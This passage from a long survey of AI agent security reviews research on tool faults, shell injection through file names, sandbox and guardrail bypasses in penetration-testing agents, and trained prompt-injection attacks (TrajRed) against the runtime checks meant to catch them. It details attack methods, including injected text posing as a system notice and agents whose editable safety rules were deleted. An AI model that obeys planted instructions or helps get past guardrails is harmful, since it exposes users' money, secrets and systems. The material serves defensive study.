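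Feng and colleagues ran the program on 80 tool functions in five domains and report that it exposed more errors with fewer queries than the methods they compared it with. Every group gets at least one request, so they also claim complete coverage of the input space. But a language model drew up the groups, and any kind of mistake it left out is not tested.

These errors matter for security because an attacker could exploit a bad guess without planting any suspicious instruction. For example, a guest might politely ask the owner's assistant for weekly access and receive a permanent key. Feng and colleagues did not test such an attack. The fix is largely the same with or without an attacker. The tool should reject impossible dates, and the program should ask the owner before granting anything permanent.

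A tool's description sometimes causes a wrong call, since it may be the only information the model has about the tool. *ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes descriptions that leave out important limits, those that make a tool sound narrower than it is, and those that are wrong. Its running example is a map search tool whose description lists the kinds of places it can find, such as coffee shops and offices, but omits that the code rejects any query of 100 characters or more.

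To find crashes, ToolFuzz analyses the tool's code to learn what input format it expects, generates many inputs in that format and keeps those that cause an error. It then shows a language model the tool's description and asks it to call the tool with each failing input. If the model refuses, ToolFuzz discards the input because the description already rules it out. For each remaining input, a language model writes a natural request that contains the input, and ToolFuzz gives the request to the agent. It reports a fault only if the tool fails again. In the map example, a request containing a long string of postal addresses made the tool fail.

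Wrong answers are harder for ToolFuzz to detect than crashes because it has no list of correct answers. It sends the agent several requests that mean the same thing and compares the tool calls and the results. A request for a supermarket near San Jose returned ten places, while requests for a grocery store, a food market and a grocery market returned none. This happened because the sample code sends queries containing a few particular words, including "supermarket", to a search for buildings and all other queries to a search for natural features. ToolFuzz reports this kind of error only if the calls differ, the results differ and a language model judges the agent's answer to be wrong.

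Milev and colleagues tested 32 tools from LangChain, a widely used library for building agents, and 35 that they wrote themselves. ToolFuzz found 20 times as many failing inputs as two simpler methods of their own, which only prompt a language model to produce test requests. This figure counts inputs, not separate faults, so a hundred long addresses that all failed because one sentence about the length limit was missing would count as a hundred.

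The language model that judges the answers can also be wrong. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) describes an automated audit of 63 tools from the ToolUniverse collection. Two of its authors rechecked 198 test cases for 15 randomly chosen tools, partly to find cases where the model had misinterpreted a tool's purpose. The paper reports results only for those 15 tools.

Tool descriptions can also carry security warnings. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) studies this method for servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. It presents the method as a complement to other defences. A warning works only if the model follows it, so the tool's code also has to check the arguments.

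### Tracing text from a file name to a shell command

Suppose the banking assistant from the first section has a tool that converts bills to plain text. An attack on it could proceed as follows:

1. An outsider emails a bill to the customer. The name of the attached file contains a character that ends a command in the shell, the program that runs typed commands, and then a second command of the outsider's choosing.
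2. The assistant's program adds the email, including the file name, to the text that the model reads.
3. The customer asks the assistant to read the bill. The model proposes a call to the conversion tool and copies the file name into the argument.
4. The tool's code joins the name of the conversion program and the file name into one line of text, and passes that line to the shell.
5. The shell converts the file and then runs the second command, with all the permissions of the assistant's program.

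The model did what the customer asked and did not follow any planted instruction, so a detector that looks for such instructions could easily miss the attack. A check on which tools the agent may call would also let it through. The fault is in step 4. The tool should pass the file name to the conversion program as a separate argument, without using a shell, and should reject names with unexpected characters. NVIDIA likewise recommends cleaning file names, document titles and other outside data before they reach a command line.

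Security researchers call this a taint-style vulnerability. The outsider's text is "tainted", the place where it enters is the source, and the dangerous function it reaches is the sink. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, found a real example in a popular open-source agent. Its web interface passed a user's request to the model, which picked a document search tool and filled in the argument from the request. The tool checked that the argument contained a certain label, then passed the text after the label to Python's `eval` function, which runs text as program code. The sink was Python rather than the shell, but Python code can start shell commands. The developers have since fixed the fault.

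Liu and colleagues found weaknesses in AI agents with AgentFuzz, which combines code analysis with attacks on the running agent. AgentFuzz starts with a list of dangerous functions and traces backwards through the code to find which functions call them. Code analysis alone is unreliable because many agents are written in Python and select their tools by name while running, so the code does not show in advance which function a request will reach.

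AgentFuzz therefore uses the names of the functions and classes along the path as clues. A language model infers from them what the tool does and writes a request that should make the agent use it. AgentFuzz runs the request, records which functions the agent executed and computes

score = αS + βx⁻ᵏ − P

S is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how closely the executed functions match the path to the dangerous function. The distance x is the smallest number of steps in the code between any executed function and the dangerous one. With k = 1, a distance of 2 adds β/2 to the score, and a distance of 10 adds β/10. P is a penalty that grows each time AgentFuzz picks the same request or path, to keep the search from getting stuck. The constants α, β and k set the weights.

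AgentFuzz picks the highest-scoring request and changes it in one of two ways. If the agent used the wrong tool, a language model rewords the request. If it used the right tool but the argument failed a check in the code, a constraint solver finds a value that would pass, and AgentFuzz substitutes it for the part of the request that the agent had copied into the argument. VeriGrey, from the previous section, monitors only the sequence of tool calls, whereas AgentFuzz needs the source code and can track how far an argument gets inside a tool.

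Liu and colleagues ran AgentFuzz on 20 widely used open-source agents with web interfaces and found 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 14 of them. Existing methods had missed 24 of the 34, and 23 now have numbers in CVE, the public register of software flaws. Every vulnerability that AgentFuzz reported was exploitable, a precision 33 times that of LLMSmith, an earlier program that analyses code without running the agent. Precision does not measure how many vulnerabilities AgentFuzz missed. Liu and colleagues chose agents with web interfaces because they are more exposed to attack, so the 70% of tested agents with vulnerabilities is not an estimate for agents in general.

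Other studies rely on code analysis alone, which is quicker but leaves more for people to check. *TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched 75 open-source repositories for paths from a model's output to sensitive operations. Developers confirmed seven vulnerabilities and fixed five. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) analysed 67 repositories with more than 37,000 source files in 51 minutes. Unlike a search that flags every use of the shell, its method distinguishes dangerous functions that outside text can reach from those where the program has overwritten that text with a fixed value, and it records any checks along the way.

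The list of dangerous functions must also be longer for agents than for ordinary websites. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) adds the code that writes to an agent's memory, fills in prompt templates and loads new skills. It also warns that an auditor cannot recover every necessary fact from source code. For example, the code may not show the permissions of the account the owner uses to run the agent.

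Checking a command before the shell runs it is difficult even for a large developer. *CARE* (2026) describes a flaw in a check in Anthropic's Claude Code that was meant to recognise commands that only read data. An attacker could write other commands in a form that passed the check, although doing so reliably required getting untrusted content into the model's context. The paper's own checker parses each command, decides the clear cases by fixed rules and sends only the doubtful ones to a language model. A tool that does not use the shell does not need such a check.

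### Permissions in twelve penetration-testing agents

Once an attacker can run commands, the damage depends mostly on the permissions of the system around the model. In June 2026, Pasquini and colleagues studied this in twelve open-source agents that carry out penetration tests, which are authorised break-ins meant to find weaknesses. They chose the most popular agents that work without human help and that their makers advertise for testing systems from the outside. Their popularity ranged from 379 to almost 26,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub.

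The imagined attacker owns the system that the agent is testing, starts with no knowledge of the agent, and wants to take over the machine of the person running the test. The researchers could read all the code and configuration files and run the agents, so their review was white-box in the software sense. They kept the default settings but switched on every optional sandbox and guardrail and replaced default passwords. They assumed that the agent's owners wipe its working environment after each job. These choices made the agents harder to attack.

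Most of the agents have two main parts, an orchestrator and a worker. The orchestrator runs the planning loop, holds the keys to outside services and issues tool calls. The worker carries out the commands and is the part that contacts the system being tested. It usually runs in a container, an environment meant to be isolated from the rest of the machine.

Pasquini and colleagues set up a decoy server to get into the worker. It held an encrypted file of apparently valuable passwords and the only program that could open it. The program contained a deliberate bug, of a kind that honest developers also introduce, and opening the file triggered the bug and ran the attacker's command. The decoy contained no planted instructions. Three decoys of this type, each tried once on every combination of ten agents and six models, succeeded in 176 of 180 runs. In the other four, the model refused to begin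 the penetration test.

These runs used versions of the agents rebuilt in a common framework with their original prompts and main tools. The 97.8% success rate also applies to penetration-testing agents, which have good reason to download and run files from a hostile machine, whereas office assistants seldom do.

Seven of the twelve agents had guardrails. Some blocked particular commands or allowed only certain programs, and others checked that the target was within the agreed scope. One also looked for prompt injection. In all seven, an attacker who controlled the worker could still use it against any target.

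The reason was the same in all seven. The guardrails on the orchestrator checked the commands that the model proposed, but nothing checked what the worker actually did. RedAmon, for example, compares the proposed target with a list of about 150 sensitive internet domains, such as those of governments and banks, and has a language model judge each tool call. But an attacker with a direct connection to the worker can send it commands without any tool call reaching the orchestrator for checking. The operator would normally see no sign of this, because the commands appear only in the worker's raw logs.

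The guardrails were also weak against a manipulated model. They might block a scan of a forbidden domain when the model proposed it directly, but allow it if the model wrote the same command into a script and ran the script. In the banking example, a check on payees in the assistant's program would block a bad payment proposed by the model, but not one made by a thief who had stolen the assistant's bank credentials. A limit set by the bank would apply to both the model and the thief.

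Pasquini and colleagues recommend sending all of the worker's traffic through a separate program that blocks forbidden destinations and whose rules the worker cannot change. If an owner also needs to restrict which files or commands the worker can use, the operating system should enforce those limits.

In 11 of the 12 agents, the attacker could also steal secrets that the worker doesn't need, such as the keys for paid model services. In RedAmon, both parts held the same internal key, and anyone with that key could read every user's stored conversations, including passwords they had typed.

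The attacker gained some access to the operator's own machine through ten agents and could run any command there through eight. Three of the ten had no sandbox, so an attacker who controlled the worker already controlled the machine. Most of the others gave their containers too many permissions. Some extra permissions have a purpose. For example, a network scanner has to send specially built packets that a container normally can't send. But AIRecon connected its worker to the operator's entire network, where the orchestrator accepted chat messages without a password. An attacker could send the orchestrator an ordinary-looking request to run Python code, and it would run the code on the operator's machine. PentAGI by default gave its agent's container control of Docker, the software that creates containers, so the attacker could create another container with access to the whole disk.

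Pasquini and colleagues propose treating the worker as hostile from the start. It should hold no secrets and have only a few narrow channels to the orchestrator. A scanner that needs special permissions should run in its own container, and the model should be able to set only a short list of options. They do not report testing this design, and they say it only partly solves the problem of poisoned memories, because a person can't approve every note an agent saves.

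The researchers work for Cracken, which sells automated security testing, so they have a commercial interest in finding faults in free alternatives. But they list the exact version of each agent's code that they examined, so others can check the findings.

### Four failures in NVIDIA's assessments

NVIDIA's red team found similar faults in agents with more ordinary jobs, most of them chat assistants. The agents it exploited typically had some of the same four failures.

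The most common weakness was missing access control. Several agents each held one employee's credentials but answered anyone on the company's internal network. A colleague with no right to that employee's files could ask the agent for them, and could often extract the credentials too. NVIDIA recommends limiting each agent to named users and giving it no more permissions than the person making the request has.

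The team considers arbitrary code execution the most damaging failure. Many agents have a general command tool because it saves their developers from writing a separate tool for each job. Removing it does not always prevent code execution, because an agent that can write files can change a configuration file that another program later runs. Owners therefore need to let the agent write only to a folder from which nothing runs, and run any remaining command tool in an isolated environment.

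Open outbound network access let the testers send data out and connect directly to the agent's machine. Where the owner had blocked unknown destinations, they had to work through the agent's chat, which was slower and less reliable. This suggests that permission limits help, though only a controlled test could show how well they withstand attackers who adapt to them.

The last failure was storing secrets in plain text where the agent could read them. Developers often put keys in environment variables, which are settings that every program in the environment can read. This is reasonable when only the developer's own code runs there, but an agent with a command tool can print the keys. Even when the network was closed, the testers sometimes obtained secrets through the chat by leading the agent towards them in small steps. NVIDIA advises keeping secrets in a separate manager and using credentials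 that expire after each task.

The article does not report how many agents the team examined or how many had each failure, so "most common" is its only indication of frequency. NVIDIA also sells hardware and software for running AI agents, and a summary at the top of the article names NVIDIA's own sandbox, OpenShell, as a suitable defence. Pasquini and colleagues' review found similar faults, which makes the list more credible because readers can look up the code behind that review. But the two teams may have found the same faults because both were looking for them.

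### Root access through the chat window

Testers can find some serious faults without inside access. ZwillGen, a US law firm that offers security assessments, described one such case in an account carried by the legal publisher Mondaq in July 2026. Using only the chat interface available to every customer, its testers gained lasting root access (full administrative control) to the environment in which an unnamed consumer assistant ran.

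Running shell commands was practically a standard feature of the chat. When the agent lacked permission to open an outside connection, it tried one connection service after another until one gave the testers a way in. The testers then found the agent's safety rules in ordinary text files that its own account could edit, and deleted the rules. The altered agent helped them explore its surroundings and wrote a plan for further attacks, which they did not carry out. They also had it write an email with hidden instructions for another user's agent, to show that an attack might spread.

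This evidence is weaker than the review of the twelve agents. ZwillGen sells such tests, and nobody else can check the result because the product is unnamed. On 28 August, ZwillGen removed the account of root access from the version of *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026) on its own site. The revised text includes no reason for the removal. The firm may have doubted the account or wanted to protect a client.

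The revised version keeps the general findings about prompt-based rules, excessive tool access and exposed secrets. It adds that human approval can fail when an agent splits an important action into small, harmless-looking steps. It also retells a news story about an Australian gym member who asked an AI assistant to book a class. The assistant cancelled another member's place on the waiting list, which moved its own user up. Nobody had attacked the assistant. The booking system should not have allowed one member to cancel another's place.

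If the original account is accurate, a black-box test can find faults as serious as those found by a code review. It also became less of a black-box test as it went on, because control of the shell gave the testers the files, keys and network layout that an owner would give a white-box tester at the start. If the agent had refused to run commands, the testers might never have learned that its safety rules were editable. An owner could have found this out in minutes by checking the file permissions.

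Black-box testers can also get inside knowledge by asking the agent. SC Media (2026) reports that AgentBreaker, an open-source scanner that NVIDIA researchers presented in August, begins by questioning the agent about its purpose and tools. It repeats the questions in several fresh sessions because a single answer may be incomplete or evasive. Even so, the reported attack success rates were only about 6% to 16%, depending on the model that wrote the attacks, and SC Media does not explain what counts as one attempt.

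The table lists the main weaknesses in prompts, planning and tool permissions, in that order. The middle column shows access that is enough to find each weakness, though an outsider may sometimes find one with less by luck.

| Weakness | Access needed to find it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules exist only in a prompt or in a file the agent can edit | Chat to get past the rules; file permissions to find the cause | Enforce limits outside the model; stop the agent from editing its rules |
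| Outside text enters the system prompt or passes for the user's message | Code that assembles the prompt | Keep outside text out of the system prompt; use the provider's format for tool results |
| Agent guesses when a request is impossible or incomplete | Tool documentation and tool calls | Reject impossible values; ask the user before lasting changes |
| Tool description is incomplete or wrong | Tool code for crashes; tool calls and results for wrong answers | Correct the description; check arguments in the code |
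| Outside text reaches a shell or a function that runs code | Source code, and a running agent to confirm the fault | Avoid the shell; pass outside text as a separate, checked argument |
| Guardrail checks the orchestrator but not the worker | Code and system design | Filter the worker's traffic from outside; use operating-system limits |
| Agent uses one person's credentials for anyone who asks | An ordinary account on the internal network | Restrict who can use the agent; match its permissions to the user's |
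| Agent can connect to any internet address | Network settings, or the ability to run commands | Block all destinations except those the task needs |
| Agent can read stored keys and passwords | Configuration and environment variables; sometimes chat alone | Use a separate secrets manager and short-lived credentials |
| Container has more permissions than its job needs | Container configuration | Remove them; isolate the few tools that need special permissions |

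## An experiment that turns recorded attacks into runtime checks

Owners can repair most of the faults in the previous section by changing code or permissions. A model's tendency to follow planted text is harder to repair, but owners can keep the traces of past attacks and use them to recognise new ones while the agent is working. Zhu and Yang (2026) tested this idea in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, using an attack program called TrajRed and a runtime defence called TrajGuard. TrajRed uses the agent's traces to learn how to write planted instructions. TrajGuard gives summaries of TrajRed's attacks to a language model that checks the agent's later runs.

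The experiment uses AgentDojo tasks with a single place where an attacker can plant text. The attacker plants the text once and cannot intervene after the agent starts. TrajRed works from the user's task, the attacker's goal and a list of tool calls that would achieve that goal, and it records the calls the agent makes. It doesn't use the target model's weights, so the test is grey-box.

### A score for partial progress

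For each attacker goal, AgentDojo supplies a sequence of tool calls that achieves it, which Debenedetti and colleagues thought might help testers to design stronger attacks. Zhu and Yang use such a sequence, the reference path, to score every run. If the path has K calls and the agent makes the first M of them in the right order, the progress score is

R = M / K

The agent may make other calls in between. The score is 0 if the agent never makes the first call on the path and 1 if it makes them all.

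In one Slack task, the user asks the agent to find the channel with the fewest messages and add Alice to it. The attacker wants the agent to collect the messages from every channel and post them on an outside website. The reference path has six calls: one to list the channels, four to read them and one to post the web page. Zhu and Yang first planted a generic text telling the agent to drop its earlier instructions. The agent made the first five calls but never posted anything, so the attack failed with a score of 5/6, or 0.833. TrajRed's text for the same case was disguised as a system notice and listed the tool calls in order, and the agent made all six calls.

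The score of 0.833 may overstate how close the generic text came to succeeding. An agent has to list the channels and read them to find the one with the fewest messages, so it could have made the first five calls for the user's own task. Zhu and Yang do not report the agent's score on this task without an attack. In the travel tasks, three differently worded templates never succeeded, yet each had an average score of exactly 14.3%. Identical scores from different texts look more like the result of calls the agent would have made anyway than a sign that planted text can partly steer an agent, which is how Zhu and Yang interpret such scores. The paper also finds that overlap between the tools for the user's task and those for the attack correlates weakly with progress (0.21) and not with success (−0.01).

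The score can also be too low, because an agent may reach the attacker's goal in another way. RL-Hammer, a rival attack program, succeeded in 19.0% of the travel cases, but its average progress score was only 11.9%. Zhu and Yang therefore use the score to train TrajRed but judge whether an attack has succeeded with AgentDojo's checks.

### Turning score gaps into training data

TrajRed starts from six templates, such as a message claiming that the user has changed the task. A language model, Qwen3.5-9B, rewrites a template to suit one pair of user task and attacker goal, and ordinary code then inserts the goal. Zhu and Yang had the untrained model write ten versions of every template for each of the 559 training pairs and ran each version on the agent, making about 33,500 runs.

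They then compared versions written for the same task, goal and template, so that no version could win because its task was easier. In each comparison, the version with the higher progress score is the preferred one, and the gap is

ΔR = R⁺ − R⁻

where R⁺ is the score of the preferred version and R⁻ that of the other. They discarded comparisons with a gap below 0.1. On a path of ten calls or fewer, this removes only exact ties, since a single call changes the score by at least 0.1. They kept 16,143 comparisons.

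The training method is a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a model more likely to write the preferred text and less likely to write the other. The loss for one comparison is

L = −ΔR · log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] )

Here y⁺ is the preferred version and y⁻ is the other. π(y) is the probability that the model in training writes y for this task, and π₀(y) is the same probability for an untrained copy. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β, set to 0.05, scales the comparison. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to write y⁺ rather than y⁻, relative to the untrained copy.

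Ordinary DPO has no factor ΔR, so it gives every comparison the same weight. Suppose one text takes the agent through five of the six Slack calls, another through two and a third through one. ΔR is 0.5 between the first and second texts and about 0.17 between the second and third, so when this factor is included, the first comparison has three times as much influence on training.

### How much stronger the attacks became

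Zhu and Yang attacked an agent based on the small model Qwen3-4B. They tested 141 pairs of task and goal held back from training: 82 from the office workspace, 29 from the bank, 16 from Slack and 14 from the travel agency. They attacked each pair with all six of TrajRed's rewritten templates and report an average attack success rate of 41.8%. The best rival program, AdvAgent, achieved 34.9%, and the best unmodified template achieved 21.3%.

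These averages give the four settings equal weight, although the office has five times as many pairs as Slack. About two-thirds of TrajRed's lead over AdvAgent comes from the 16 Slack pairs. If every pair counted equally, the success rates would be about 29% for TrajRed and 25% for AdvAgent. TrajRed succeeded in 77.1% of runs in Slack, 44.0% in travel, 29.3% in banking and 16.9% in the office. In banking, one of the unmodified templates did slightly better, at 31.0%.

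Zhu and Yang also trained TrajRed in other ways, which helps show what the traces contributed. The six unmodified templates had an average success rate of 12.2%. The untrained model's rewrites raised this to 28.0%, and DPO that used only success or failure raised it to 37.0%. The full method, which uses weighted progress scores, added another 4.8 points. Unweighted progress scores did worse than success or failure alone. As with VeriGrey, most of the improvement came from fitting the text to a known task, and feedback from the tool calls added less.

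### Attack memory and the two gates

TrajGuard's attack memory contains short summaries of TrajRed runs in which the agent got a substantial way along the reference path, so it can include attacks that failed near the end as well as successful ones. Each summary records the context of the attack and the pattern of tool calls that followed. Zhu and Yang built the memory only from training pairs. They give no minimum score for including a run.

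TrajGuard does not search the memory for exact matches. It supplies the summaries as background to a second copy of Qwen3.5-9B, which Zhu and Yang did not train for the job. This model gives a risk score between 0 and 1 at two points in the planning loop:

- The content gate scores text that a tool has just returned, before the agent's model reads it. It takes into account the user's task and the attack memory.
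- The action gate scores a tool call that the agent's model has proposed, before the program runs it. It also takes into account the recent history of the run.

TrajGuard lets the run continue if the score is below 0.35. From 0.35 up to 0.75, it also records a caution. At 0.75 or above, it ends the run.

In the bill example, the content gate would check whether the file contains instructions that would give the assistant a new task. If that gate missed the planted lines, the action gate could still flag a payment to someone the user had not mentioned, unless the payee's details were also meant to come from the file.

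Ending the run protects the customer's money but leaves the bill unpaid. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the assistant could plant text sure to trigger the gate. Zhu and Yang measured utility only in runs without attacks, so their results do not show how often the assistant still completes a user's task when attacked.

### Results against two simpler defences

The table shows the average attack success rates for the held-out pairs, with benign utility in the last column.

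| Defence | Unmodified templates | RL-Hammer | AdvAgent | TrajRed | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2% | 16.6% | 34.9% | 41.8% | 54.0% |
| Repeated prompt | 9.9% | 12.6% | 27.1% | 31.9% | 42.8% |
| Detector | 1.3% | 5.2% | 9.0% | 6.4% | 27.8% |
| TrajGuard | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 52.7% |

TrajGuard stopped every TrajRed attack and lowered utility by 1.3 points. It also stopped every attack by AdvAgent and RL-Hammer, although its memory did not contain the texts of those attacks. At least one attack from an unmodified template succeeded.

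The two simpler defences come with AgentDojo. The detector, as *AgentArmor* (2025) notes, is a trained classifier that scans every tool result.

Repeating the user's request after each tool call gave little protection and lowered utility by 11.2 points. The loss may be due more to the small target model than to the method. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tested the same defence on GPT-4o in *Indirect Prompt Injections*. Attack success fell from 57.7% to 27.8%, and benign utility rose slightly, from 83.0% to 85.5%.

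The detector stopped most attacks but halved benign utility. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found the same with GPT-4o, whose benign utility fell from 83.0% to 41.5%. The likely cause is false alarms. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) replayed the correct tool calls for AgentDojo's tasks with no attack and ran 15 detectors on the outputs. The second version of ProtectAI's detector flagged 30.1% of these harmless outputs, which would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. PIGuard gave its highest injection score to a message confirming a password change.

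Better detectors are available, though. In Liu's test, a 2026 model from Horizon-Labs flagged none of the harmless AgentDojo outputs at its normal setting. With the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, it caught 82.2% of the injected outputs. Zhu and Yang do not name their detector, but its results resemble those of the older models, so TrajGuard's lead over it is weak evidence of how TrajGuard would compare with a newer detector.

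### The cost to ordinary work

If Zhu and Yang ran each ordinary task once, the loss of 1.3 points amounts to about one task. But benign utility can hide false alarms when the agent is weak, because wrongly stopping a run that would have failed anyway does not lower the score. The unprotected agent failed 46% of its tasks. The paper does not report a false-alarm rate for the gates, which would show how often they wrongly stopped a run.

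The paper also reports the same unprotected agent's benign utility as 54.0% in the defence results and 30.8% in a comparison of target models of different sizes. It does not specify which tasks either figure covers. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks, and 71 of them have the single place for planted text that the experiment requires, so the two figures may cover different sets of tasks.

The numbers do not support completion rates of 54.0% on the 71 tasks and 30.8% on all 97. Completing 54.0% of the 71 tasks means completing about 38, but 30.8% of 97 is only about 30. Giving the four settings equal weight does not help, because the figure for all 97 tasks would still be at least 34%. The reverse, 54.0% on all 97 tasks and 30.8% on the 71, is no more plausible. With equal weight for every task, the agent would have completed 52 of the 97 tasks but only 22 of the 71, which would require 30 successes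 among the other 26 tasks.

Zhu and Yang may have used different model settings for the two measurements, or counted some tasks more than once. The comparison between 54.0% and 52.7% is probably still fair, because they report changing only the defence between those runs. The 54.0% is less reliable as an estimate of how useful the agent is.

### What the memory contributes

Zhu and Yang credit TrajGuard's results to combining red-team traces with repeated checks. To test the design, they switched off one gate at a time. 1.4% of TrajRed's attacks succeeded with only the action gate, and none succeeded with only the content gate. Adding the action gate to the content gate lowered the average progress score from 2.9% to 2.7%, so the action gate contributed almost nothing in this test. It might matter more against an attack whose text looks harmless, such as the malicious file name in the previous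 section.

They also varied the blocking threshold from 0.55 to 0.95. Attack success stayed at 0.0% and benign utility at 52.7% throughout. This suggests that the scoring model gave few scores in that range, so moving the threshold would give an owner little control over the trade-off between security and utility.

All of these versions used the attack memory. The paper does not report a run with the same gates and an empty memory, so the memory's own contribution is unknown. In the Slack case, TrajGuard gave four reasons for blocking the attack: the planted text tried to override the user's instructions, led the agent away from its task, told it to send private messages to an outside address, and resembled attacks in the memory. The language model could have found the first three without any memory, although a model's stated reasons are not reliable evidence of what determined its score.

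Other defences have cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo to zero with no record of past attacks. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to find planted instructions in the agent's input and then removes them. With GPT-4.1 as both agent and guard, the attack success rate fell from 54.5% to 0.00%, even though they counted an attack as successful if any of four stock attacks worked on a case. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also achieved 0.00% with a model that cleans every tool result before the agent reads it. The agent completed 69% of its tasks under attack, because it can carry on after the text is cleaned but not after the run is ended. They concluded that the attacks in existing benchmarks are too weak. These studies used different agents and attacks from Zhu and Yang's, so they don't show that TrajGuard would do as well without its memory.

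The examples in TrajGuard's memory may have made up for the small size of its scoring model. When Shi and colleagues used Qwen3-8B as the guard, it missed 27% of injected samples, or 16% when it reasoned before answering, while Qwen3-32B missed almost none. TrajGuard's scoring model is only slightly larger than Qwen3-8B. But it is from a newer generation, has a different prompt and gets several chances to stop each run, any of which could also explain the result.

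*Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (2026) includes the kind of comparison missing here. With its runtime judge, trained from Qwen3-4B, 16.7% of attacks succeeded when the judge had no memory and 8.3% when it had one. However, that memory records security-relevant details from the current run, so the result does not show whether storing past attacks helps.

A store of past attacks can also make a guard refuse harmless requests. In *MEMBRANE*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared guards against harmful requests from users, rather than planted text. Existing guards with adaptive memories refused 28% to 53% of the harmless requests in AgentHarm, a benchmark that matches each harmful request with a harmless counterpart. Choi and colleagues attribute this to memories that record what to block but not what to allow. Their own guard, which stores each attack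 with a similar harmless request, refused 7% to 14%. TrajGuard's memory contains only attacks. Its small loss of utility suggests that this did little harm on AgentDojo, but AgentDojo's ordinary tasks are not designed to resemble attacks.

The way Zhu and Yang divided their data may also have helped the memory. They held out pairs of user task and attacker goal, but not whole goals. The Slack tasks, for example, have five attacker goals, each paired with 16 user tasks. Unless all 16 pairs for a goal were in the test set, TrajRed was also trained on that goal, and the memory may contain an attack with the same aim and even the same web address. TrajGuard's success against AdvAgent and RL-Hammer suggests that it can handle unfamiliar wording, but both programs were used with the same goals, so this doesn't show that it can handle unfamiliar goals. Holding out some goals altogether would test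 that.

### What zero successes can prove

An attack success rate of 0.0% in a test does not mean that the true rate is zero. If each attack has a probability p of succeeding and the cases are independent, the probability of seeing no successes in n cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The usual 95% limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%. For 141 cases,

(1 − p)¹⁴¹ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/141) ≈ 0.021

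A defence that lets through about 21 of every 1,000 attacks would therefore have a one-in-twenty chance of a perfect result in this experiment.

Zhu and Yang ran six TrajRed texts on each of the 141 pairs, for a total of 846 runs. If those runs were independent, the limit would be about 0.35%, but six texts with the same task and goal are likely to succeed or fail together. The pairs are not fully independent either, because they share at most 35 attacker goals. In the extreme case where the outcome depended only on the goal, there would be at most 35 independent cases, and the limit would be at least 8%.

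These limits apply only to more attacks of the same kind. TrajRed learned to defeat an agent without TrajGuard, so its attacks were not adapted to the defence. Its training did not penalise conspicuous text, and the Slack attack contained an open claim to override the user's instructions. The gates are also language models that take the attacker's text as input, so that text might mislead them as well as the agent.

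Zhu and Yang leave it to future work to study attackers who know about the gates, plant text in several places, or interact with the agent repeatedly. They could start by retraining TrajRed with TrajGuard switched on, so that a text gets a high progress score only if it passes both gates.

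## Experiments that repeat attack and repair

TrajRed never trained against TrajGuard, whereas a repeated cycle of attack and repair gives the attacker time to respond to the defence. The tester attacks the system, repairs it and attacks the repaired version. Every attack that still succeeds reveals a weakness that the last repair did not fix. OpenAI runs such a cycle on its own products, but the designs below come from research experiments.

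Repetition also makes the results harder to interpret. The attacks change from round to round, so a falling attack success rate may mean that the defence has improved or that the attacks have become weaker. A repair can undo an earlier one or stop the system from doing ordinary work. Testers therefore need to replay the old attacks, repeat the ordinary tasks, and test the finished defence against an attacker that was not used to build it.

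### A chat system that writes its own rules

Slater (2025), in *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models*, built a chat system that writes a new rule after each failure, without going offline or retraining its model. It handles a message as follows:

1. A filter compares the user's message with the stored rules and blocks it if a blocking rule matches.
2. If the message passes, the chat model writes a reply.
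3. A judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, reads the message and the reply before the user sees the reply, and withholds it if it is harmful.
4. After each harmful reply, another model, GPT-4 Turbo, writes a rule meant to catch similar messages. The filter starts using it about two seconds later.

The rules take two forms. A text pattern blocks messages in which certain words appear close together. A similarity rule stores an embedding of the harmful message, which is a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and blocks a new message if

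cos(v, r) ≥ θ

where v is the embedding of the new message, r is the stored one and θ is a threshold. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction. The rules that Slater prints have thresholds of 0.85 and 0.90.

In five trials, each starting with no rules, Slater sent the system 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection. The chat model was Mistral-7B, which has no safety training. On average, 0.27% of the requests led to a harmful reply that reached the user. The system wrote about 240 rules per trial, which blocked 278 of the 520 requests before the model read them. The rules also blocked 4.38% of 260 harmless requests.

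The 0.27% rate mainly reflects the performance of the judge, GPT-4o. As Slater acknowledges, the rate would stay low without any rules, because GPT-4o catches almost everything the filter misses. Slater also uses GPT-4o to measure the experiments' results, so a harmful reply it failed to recognise might not count as a successful attack.

The rules' contribution is clearer in another experiment, in which the system learned from the first 260 requests and then stopped writing rules. Its 159 rules blocked 178 of the remaining 260 harmful requests (68.5%) and 6 of 260 harmless ones (2.3%). The judge caught all but one of the harmful requests that the rules missed. The rules mainly save time, since the filter takes 11 to 15 milliseconds and the judge takes about a second. But harmless messages seldom match a rule, so nearly all of them still wait for the judge.

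Slater tested chat models that answer single messages, with no tools and no planted text. The attacks were static, so the system kept repairing itself but never faced an attacker trying to get around the repairs. The unseen requests came from the same list as the ones it had learned from. Slater measured false alarms but not benign utility.

Attackers could also exploit the automatic rule writing by sending messages designed to make the system write very broad rules, which would block other users. Slater raises this risk but does not test it. The main safeguard is a control panel where a person can switch off a bad rule.

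### How a rule comes to block honest bills

Suppose the banking assistant uses text patterns like Slater's to scan the files it opens. In a recorded attack, the attacker planted an instruction to transfer the balance to account 5521. The first rule blocks any file in which "transfer" comes before "account" with at most 20 characters between them.

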